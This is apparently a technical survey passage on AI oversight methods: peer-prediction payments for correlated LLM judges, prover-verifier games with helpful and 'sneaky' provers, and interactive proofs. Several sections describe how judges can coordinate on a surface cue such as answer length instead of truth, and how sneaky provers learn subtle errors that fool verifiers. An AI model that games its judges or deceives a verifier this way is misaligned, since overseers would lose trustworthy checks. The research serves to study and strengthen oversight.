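If several judges respond to a prominent feature of the text instead of its truth, or share a false belief, their reports will match for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. A peer payment rewards these matches just as it rewards matches that come from the truth.

Chen and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that their three judges' errors are independent given the truth. However, two of the judges are built on Qwen models, and one of those two is a second copy of the generator.

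Judges that share a mistake might report it truthfully, making the verdict wrong even though the equilibrium is truthful. They might also stop reporting their judgments and instead report a feature they can all detect, such as an answer's length or fluency.

### Truthful reports of the same mistake

In the running example, half the answers are right and each of two judges is right 80% of the time. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always make them together. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

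p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that accept the same false claim. In the example, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Reports match | Matching reports that are right | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% | 0.18 |
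| 0.4 | 10% | 81% | 87% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 0.50 |

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in every row, and it earns a higher payment as the judges' agreement becomes less reliable. The payment can also be higher for less accurate judges. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time, with errors correlated at ρ = 0.4, and a third is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. Averaged over each judge's two peers, the first two each earn 0.27 per task and the third earns 0.24.

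### A cue that every judge can see

Suppose half the answers are long and half are short, length is unrelated to correctness, and both judges can always tell which is which. The judges could label every long answer "correct" and every short one "incorrect".

| What the judges report | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | Determinant | Kong's payment, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their signals | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
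| Both report length | 0.50 | 0.25 | 9 |
| One reports its signal, the other length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truthful reporting remains an equilibrium, because a judge earns nothing if it alone switches to reporting length. But if the other judge reports length, a judge earns nothing by reporting truthfully and the full payment by reporting length, so truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy, even under Kong's payment. As in the earlier example with arithmetic and history questions, Kong's theorem doesn't apply, because the judges have useful information beyond their signals.

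The cue also changes where learning ends. If a share x of a population is truthful and the rest report length, truthful judges earn 0.18x under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment and the others earn 0.5(1 − x), so truthful reporting spreads only if x is above 73.5%. Output agreement has the same threshold when the alternative is always saying "correct", so the cue undoes the benefit of subtracting chance agreement. Under Kong's payment, the threshold is 88.5%.

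An imperfect cue can also have this effect. If the judges make independent mistakes when reading a balanced cue, reporting it has a higher payoff than reporting the truth whenever they read it correctly more than 80% of the time, which is their accuracy at judging correctness. Reporting a feature that they read perfectly has the same payoff as reporting the truth, 0.09, even if only 10% of answers have that feature (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09).

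Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example in which students grade essays. Their signals are right 70% of the time about quality and 90% of the time about writing style, and they always know the length. With the frequencies in that example, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would be 0.08 for agreeing on quality, 0.32 for style and 0.50 for length.

### Checking against known answers

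In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) used this problem to make a general argument against peer prediction. In their model, each agent can either spend effort to observe an item's quality or observe an irrelevant cue without effort. They prove that no mechanism that works without knowledge of the signals' statistics can guarantee that truthful reporting is the equilibrium that gives every agent the highest payoff.

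The proof starts with any two signals that a mechanism could elicit. One of them pays at least as much as the other, and that signal could be the cue, since the mechanism has no information about which signal is which. If observing quality takes effort, there are always cases in which every agent prefers the cue equilibrium.

They then suppose a trusted evaluator can check some of the reports and compare two ways to use the checks. A hybrid mechanism pays for agreement with the evaluator on checked items and uses peer prediction on the rest. Plain spot-checking uses the same payment on checked items and pays a fixed amount on the rest.

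In the running example, suppose the evaluator is always right and a careful judgment reduces the payoff by 0.03. After we subtract chance agreement, a truthful report earns an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 when checked, and a report of length earns nothing.

- Under plain spot-checking, truth is dominant once 0.3p exceeds 0.03, where p is the share of reports checked. Checking just over 10% is enough.
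- Under the hybrid, truthful judges each earn 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03, while judges that all report length earn 0.5(1 − p). Truth pays more only if p is above 56%.

Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid never needs fewer checks than plain spot-checking if the cue equilibrium exists and pays more than truth when there are no checks and effort is free. They show this holds for a long list of peer prediction mechanisms, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, under natural conditions. This result gave the paper its subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", which they dropped from the journal version, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*.

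*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that its results "refute, or at least qualify" that subtitle. The paper measures a payment rule by the share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate the same effort. It cites earlier simulations in which, once agents work reasonably hard, peer prediction responds to changes in effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks does. But it assumes that agents report truthfully and considers only small changes in effort around one equilibrium. The results show that peer payments can be useful near a good equilibrium, but they don't remove the cue equilibrium.

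For models that learn, the starting point matters more than which equilibrium has the highest reward. Judges that start above the 73.5% threshold become truthful without any checks, so Gao and colleagues' requirement is stricter than necessary for them. For judges that start below it, adding a few checks to peer prediction helps little. If careful judgment takes no effort, checking 10% of reports lowers the threshold only to 69%. Plain spot-checking has no such threshold, but when only 10% of reports are checked, the learning algorithm gets no information from the other 90%.

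### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Sharing a developer or an architecture raised the rate, by about seven percentage points each on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

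In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the models' full probabilities. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A copy of the generator is therefore a particularly poor choice of discriminator.

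For judges that choose between two labels, any two that are wrong about an answer must agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

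k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

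Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. If three judges are each wrong half the time and any two of them err independently, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of tasks or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1%.

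Models can appear to share an error when the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested gave incorrect answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but traced some of the agreement on "wrong" answers to flaws in the test.

None of these studies trained the models on peer-based rewards, so the results measure mistakes that models already share. They don't show whether judges would learn to coordinate on a cue.

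### Whether agreement tracks truth

Agreement among models is good evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions from one of the models. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. The models usually gave different wrong answers, and all four never gave the same one.

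On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, all four models agreed on a wrong answer 14.3% of the time. In the simplest version of Liu's model, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer is the chance that all M models are wrong times s^M, where s is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. With four models and s = ½, the second factor is 1/16. When the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", s is 1, so the verdict is unanimous and wrong whenever all the judges are wrong. Peer prediction with two labels therefore has none of the protection that open-ended mathematics provides.

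On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that when groups of models agreed almost completely on a reworked version of a classic puzzle, they were mostly wrong.

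Agreement still carries some information. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority votes overall. Agreement among repeated answers from a single model is less reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

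### What the remedies achieve

The most common proposal for reducing shared errors is to use judges built on different base models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it judged a claim true or false. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

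The formula for joint mistakes shows why the benefit is small. In the running example, the same reduction in correlation would lower joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Raising each judge's accuracy from 80% to 85% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower them to 6.8%. Diversity also doesn't prevent judges from relying on the same obvious cues, since models from every family can tell a long answer from a short one.

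A small set of verified answers helps with both problems. Researchers can use it to estimate how often the judges are right when they agree. If matching reports are right 87% of the time, checking 100 of them would normally estimate that figure to within about seven points. Researchers can also use the verified answers to train a program that combines the judges' reports. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that such a program, trained on a few thousand labelled examples, made the combined answers of three small models more reliable. But in Kohli's tests, established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

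Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without verified answers by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For a typical pair of models on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%. It misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

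A designer can also subtract the agreement that a known cue would produce. In the example with long and short answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment could subtract agreement between reports on different tasks of the same length. Judges that report length would then earn 1 − 1 = 0, while truthful judges would still earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. This works only for cues the designer has identified.

Kong and Schoenebeck extend this idea by asking agents to report easily obtained signals as well as their own judgment, and by paying more for information that is harder to obtain. They assume that agents with more expertise can predict what less expert agents believe. When asked which US state is closest to Africa, for example, most people guess Florida, but someone who knows it is Maine can predict that guess. The designer must either know which signals are more valuable or have enough tasks to learn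 this from the reports. If every judge believes the answer is Florida, their reports contain no evidence for Maine.

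## Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games train a generator, called the prover, to supply checkable arguments and a discriminator, called the verifier, to check them. Maine, for example, is the US state closest to Africa. If judges all believe it is Florida, a prover with the right answer could persuade them by giving them two distances to measure on a map. The prover's reward rises when the verifier accepts its claim, whether or not the claim is true, and the verifier's reward rises when its verdict is right.

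The verifier's reward depends on the correct answer, so training needs questions with known answers. The trained verifier is meant to judge correctly even when nobody knows the answer. In the original game, the prover argues for "yes" even if its own signal is "no". The game isn't designed to make the prover truthful, and it succeeds if the verifier's verdicts are accurate anyway.

### Completeness and soundness

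Prover-verifier games come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. For example, to show that 8,633 is not prime, the prover has to search for its factors, 89 and 97, but the verifier only has to multiply them. If 8,633 were prime, no two smaller whole numbers would pass this check.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between neural networks. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted. The verifier needs both properties, since it could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

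The verifier reads an input x and the prover's message z, and gives a probability v to each possible label. Each player minimises a loss:

- verifier's loss = average of −log v(y | x, z)
- prover's loss = average of −log v(1 | x, z)

Here y is the correct label and 1 stands for "yes". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the prover's loss is 0.11. The verifier's loss is also 0.11 if "yes" is right, but 2.30 if it is wrong. The players' interests therefore conflict only when the claim is false. The verifier's loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

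### Eight orders of play

The equilibria depend on the players' losses, on who chooses a strategy first, and on whether each player chooses before or after seeing the question (the problem instance). For a neural network, choosing a strategy means fixing its weights. The solution is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose at once, and a Stackelberg equilibrium if one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first and the other (the follower) responds optimally.

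Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders. In the table, "necessary" means that every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" means that every equilibrium is complete and sound. The last column shows whether gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, finds a good protocol in a small test problem.

| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong | Gradient descent succeeds |
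|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem | yes |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | no | no | trivial verifier | no |
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing | yes, locally |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing | yes, locally |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier | no |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone | no |
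| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier | no |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier | no |

A verifier that chooses its strategy after the instance appears can pick "always say yes" for a true claim and "always say no" for a false one. This trivial verifier has zero loss but has learned nothing about checking arguments.

**Flood-the-zone.** If the prover leads, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. Suppose half the claims are true. A verifier that responds optimally gives "yes" an average probability of one half, however informative the messages are. The prover can only affect how that probability varies from claim to claim, and any variation raises its average loss because −log is convex. Uninformative messages leave the verifier at 50% on every claim, for a loss of 0.69. Messages that move it to 80% on half the claims and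 20% on the other half give a loss of 0.92. Fully revealing messages give an infinite loss, because the verifier then assigns "yes" a probability of zero on false claims. Anil and colleagues named this failure after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people stop trying to find out what is true.

**Coordination problem.** When both players move at once, a complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends meaningless messages and the verifier ignores them. The prover gains nothing by sending better messages that the verifier will ignore, and the verifier gains nothing by reading meaningless ones. The consensus game and the peer payments have the same kind of uninformative equilibrium.

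### Why the verifier has to commit first

In the two orders that work, the verifier chooses its strategy before the instance appears and before the prover moves. The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy available.

If the verifier commits to accepting a claim exactly when the prover supplies a valid proof, the prover's best response is to prove every true claim, since acceptance lowers the prover's loss. No message can get a false claim accepted. The verifier is then always right and its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so the verifier's loss must be zero at every equilibrium of this game.

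If a verifier isn't sound, it accepts some message for a false claim with positive probability. The prover will find and send that message, so the verifier's loss is above zero and this can't be an equilibrium. The same is true of a verifier that isn't complete, because it has some doubt about a true claim whatever the prover sends. The verifier is therefore complete and sound in every equilibrium.

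Conversely, if a protocol is complete and sound and its prover supplies the proofs, neither player has a reason to change strategy, because the verifier's loss is zero and the prover cannot gain on any claim.

This argument can fail if the verifier is perfectly sound. Such a verifier gives "yes" zero probability on false claims, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does on true ones, and it has no incentive to supply proofs. The argument works if the prover optimizes its response to each claim separately, or if the verifier always gives "yes" at least a small probability.

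Commitment removes the coordination problem because the follower responds to the leader's strategy. If the verifier leads and starts to accept good proofs, the prover will begin to send them. In the simultaneous game, the verifier would have to start reading messages while they were still meaningless.

### Learning to prove a single bit

Anil and colleagues studied learning in a toy problem called the binary erasure channel. The input is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the verifier must determine which from the prover's message alone. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers 1, whatever the input. It can send message 1 only if the input is 1 and message 0 only if the input is 0, so either message proves what the input is. It can always send message 2, which amounts to staying silent.

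A small added penalty keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the verifier's best response is to accept a proof 95% of the time and a confession 5% of the time. How often it accepts silence depends on what the prover tends to hide. The table applies the formulas to three prover strategies.

| Prover's strategy | Verifier accepts silence | Prover's average loss |
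|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 50% | 0.69 |
| Proves half the 1s, confesses half the 0s | 50% | 1.13 |
| Proves every 1, silent on every 0 | 5% | 1.57 |

Suppose the players begin in the middle row and learn simultaneously, so that the prover treats the current acceptance rates as fixed. When the input is 1, the verifier accepts a proof 95% of the time and silence only 50%, so the prover sends more proofs. When the input is 0, the verifier accepts silence 50% of the time and a confession only 5%, so the prover confesses less. Silence therefore becomes a sign that the input is 0, so the verifier accepts it less and less. The players end in the bottom row, where the verifier accepts only proofs.

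This outcome is good for the verifier, but the prover's loss is more than twice what it would be if it always stayed silent. A prover that moved first would anticipate the verifier's response and choose silence.

Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient descent reaches the proof-checking equilibrium from any start at which every message has a positive probability, and that gradient descent with the prover as leader ends in silence. When the verifier leads, they report only local convergence, which means that learning succeeds if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, and they give no separate theorem.

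The proof of the positive result for simultaneous learning assumes that the verifier learns so much faster than the prover that it always plays its best response. Without this assumption, learning can fail. For example, a slow verifier might start by accepting message 1 only 30% of the time and silence 50% of the time. A fast prover would then stop sending message 1. Without examples of the message, the verifier could not learn that it is reliable, and both would be stuck at the uninformative equilibrium.

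### Testing a frozen verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking proofs. It may have learned to look for some accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with true claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier after training, then trained the prover further against it and searched directly for messages it would accept.

In the erasure problem, the verifier passed both tests, accepting every true claim and no false ones. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct label. Under attack, this verifier accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables list this result as a precision of zero, but if half the claims are true and the verifier accepts them all, precision is 50%. The zero is the share of false claims that it rejected.)

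A harder task used images of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing a small plus sign that was either red or blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the image, and the prover was trained to make it answer "blue". The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch. The verifier learned to look there and base its answer on what it found. It resisted further training of the prover completely and the direct search almost completely (0.99). These are the best results from four training runs, measured at the most favourable point because the verifier's performance kept fluctuating.

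### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their prover solved school mathematics problems in words, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, regardless of its reasoning.

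A single prover played two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover had to write incorrect ones that it accepted. Let q be 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the verifier's score. The theory requires a reward r(v, q) with two properties:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so fitting the role always matters more than being convincing.
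- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier leads, equilibrium is again necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. Completeness is stronger here than in the original game, because the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly as well as convince the verifier. The proof assumes provers can use any rule that maps problems to solutions. It also relies on the verifier's loss being zero at equilibrium, which requires an available verifier that can judge every solution it receives without error. A small language model may not be able to do that.

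Training went in rounds, each with two phases:

1. A new verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture written by the initial prover and by the provers from all earlier rounds.
2. A new prover learned by reinforcement learning to convince this verifier, with its role picked at random for each problem.

Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the collection of solutions carried over. Early sneaky solutions contained blatant errors, such as adding 45 and 90 to get 110. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was computing 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four.

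The reward that worked best breaks the conditions of the theorem. It compares each solution's score with the batch average and gives −1 to anything below average. A solution that fits its role but scores slightly below average earns −1, while one that violates its role and scores 0.2 above average earns −0.2. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that essentially meets the conditions, but it trained worse. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two provers apart throughout training with this reward, but could only guess by the last round with the reward that breaks the conditions.

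The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's. At 1/10,000, training became unstable, and at equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

### Human checking and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, a property they call legibility. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When they trained with the game instead, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the initial model's and correct much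 more often.

This is encouraging, since the training used no human judgments. The evidence that people also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover from the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and note that their comparison may exaggerate it, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it.

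More recent models show a similar tension without any such game. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models and gave partial chains to two much weaker models to finish. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy but eleventh for helpfulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The test measures whether honest reasoning is useful to a weak reader, so a text could score well and still contain an error that the reader would miss.

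### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work. A solver, trained only for correctness, finds an answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, whether or not that answer is right. This is truthful reporting, with the solver's answer as the signal and the translator's answer as the report. A program can check faithfulness by comparing the two answers, so the method needs no peer payments.

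A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes solutions that support wrong answers. The verifier must accept the faithful translator's solution whenever its answer is correct and reject every solution with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that, with the verifier as leader, a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier meets these two conditions. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator writes a solution that supports the wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it. The theorem therefore no longer requires a prover that can solve every problem.

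They tested two rounds of this game with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3 |

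The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so their accuracy had to be almost the same. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no human study, but they report that the translations became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They acknowledge that the ordinary game may also have scored low because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

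The reward used in the experiments again differs from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the faithful translator earns more for a convincing text even if the solver is wrong. In the experiments, it lost reward for being more convincing than average about a wrong answer, which also discouraged it from fooling the verifier.

### Allowing for errors and asking questions

The equivalence that Anil and colleagues proved requires a verifier that makes no mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use the looser standard of complexity theory. Let ε_c be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting any true claim when the prover does its job, and ε_s its highest chance of accepting any false claim under any prover. A proof system is valid if

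ε_c + ε_s < 1

This permits large errors but ensures that the verifier accepts every true claim more often than any false one. Repeating the exchange with fresh randomness and counting the acceptances can make the errors as small as desired.

Hammond and Adam-Day argue that under this standard, the verifier-led equilibria of the original game no longer match the valid proof systems in either direction. A valid system can fail to be an equilibrium because the prover could fool the verifier more often than it does. Their printed example of an invalid equilibrium is flawed because the prover's strategy is not a best response, but a simpler case shows that such equilibria exist. Suppose 98% of claims are type A and 1% are type B, all true, and the other 1% are type C, all false. The verifier can choose at random among three tests: one accepts only A, one accepts only B, and one accepts everything.

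| Tests used, half the time each | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only A" and "only B" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| "Only A" and "everything" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.01 |

The first mixture is valid. The second has the lowest average loss, so a verifier that moves first chooses it, even though this mixture can't tell B from C at all. Average loss can be low when performance is good on common claims, but soundness must hold for every claim.

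Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Their verifier minimises ε_c + ε_s, and their prover minimises ε_c − ε_s. They prove that a system is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The approximation can be loose. If the best available system has errors that add up to 0.2, the prover qualifies as responding well enough even if it could lower its loss by almost 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

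Their game also lets the verifier ask questions over many rounds, so it can check claims that have no short written proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which tests language model agents as provers, uses a classic example in which the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are not relabelled copies of each other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ, a strong prover can always answer correctly, but if they are copies it can only guess, and has about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

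Adding a second prover gives the verifier even more power. The two provers share a reward, unlike in debate, where they argue against each other. They can agree on a plan before questioning but can't communicate during it, so the verifier can compare their answers. Valid systems again correspond to approximate equilibria led by the verifier, provided the provers may coordinate their strategies in advance.

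Hammond and Adam-Day tested these games on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier. After eight rounds of training, the one-prover and two-prover versions with questioning both improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gap arose because the lone verifier trained only on its own correct verdicts, which reinforced an initial tendency to reject programs. It became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels.

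### Claims that depend on human judgment

Classical interactive proofs check computations with exact rules, but whether a long contract is acceptable depends on how a person would judge each passage. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats those judgments as answers from an oracle, a source the verifier can consult but whose workings it can't inspect. Earlier work had shown that no efficient proof system covers every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

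They get around this when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change. Suppose a verdict on a contract combines 10,000 human judgments and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. To change the verdict, the prover must misreport more than 100. If the verifier picks 300 of the judgments at random and asks a person to check them, it will catch at least one of the misreported ones about 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to check that the prover asked the right questions, which is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers. It does this with further interactive proofs and checksums that commit the prover to its answers early on.

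The number of human judgments needed grows roughly as 1/ε regardless of the contract's length, but it also rises with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers. The researchers designed this verifier by hand, so learning does not have to find it. The guarantee covers agreement with the human judgments, which can be wrong.

### Optimal responses and a few rounds of training

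The equilibrium theorems assume that the follower finds its best response and that the leader anticipates it, but the experiments train two learners alternately for a few rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, and say they aim for an approximate local one.

Their training also differs from the theorem because the verifier follows rather than leads. Each new verifier learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, so it responds to past attacks without accounting for how the next prover will respond to it. The proof that equilibrium is sufficient therefore doesn't apply. Alternating responses may also fail to settle, since learners with opposed interests can cycle.

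Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that does make the verifier lead. The prover learns much faster than the verifier, and the verifier corrects its updates for how the prover will react to each change in the verifier's weights. These updates converge with high probability, but only locally. They also require the verifier to learn slowly, whereas the proof for simultaneous learning in the erasure problem required it to learn fast. The correction involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight of the prover, which is infeasible for a language model, and they left the correction out of their own experiments.

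Related work has the same gap. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains an image classifier with a helpful and an adversarial prover, and its idealised guarantee assumes that the classifier and the adversarial prover both play optimally. In the theory of *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a generator commits to a threshold for accepting evidence from helpful and sneaky searchers, but training replaces the sneaky searcher with noise added to the evidence. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) lists other methods with a leader and a follower, including one that assigns these roles to a language model and the reward model that trains it. In some games, the verifier isn't the right leader. The prover leads in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) because the proof fixes the prover's strategy before constructing its opponent's.

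Developers who can't prove that training has reached an equilibrium can still test the finished verifier by attacking it. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against their frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Some still fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round.

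Such tests measure how much effort it takes to fool the verifier, but soundness requires that no amount of effort can fool it. A verifier that accepts one wrong solution in a thousand performs well on average, but if its mistakes are independent, a prover that tries 1,000 wrong solutions to the same problem has a 63% chance of getting one accepted.

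## Preference games, where learning converges but truth is not guaranteed

Researchers can prove that learning converges in preference games, whereas prover-verifier training has no such guarantee. In these zero-sum games, two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The payoff depends only on the judge's preference, so learning can converge quickly to a false answer.

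### From scores to a game

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer y a score r(y). Under the common Bradley–Terry model, people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))). Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

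Scores cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of people and three answers. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, the third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent between the two answers in any other pair. If the groups are equally large, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3.

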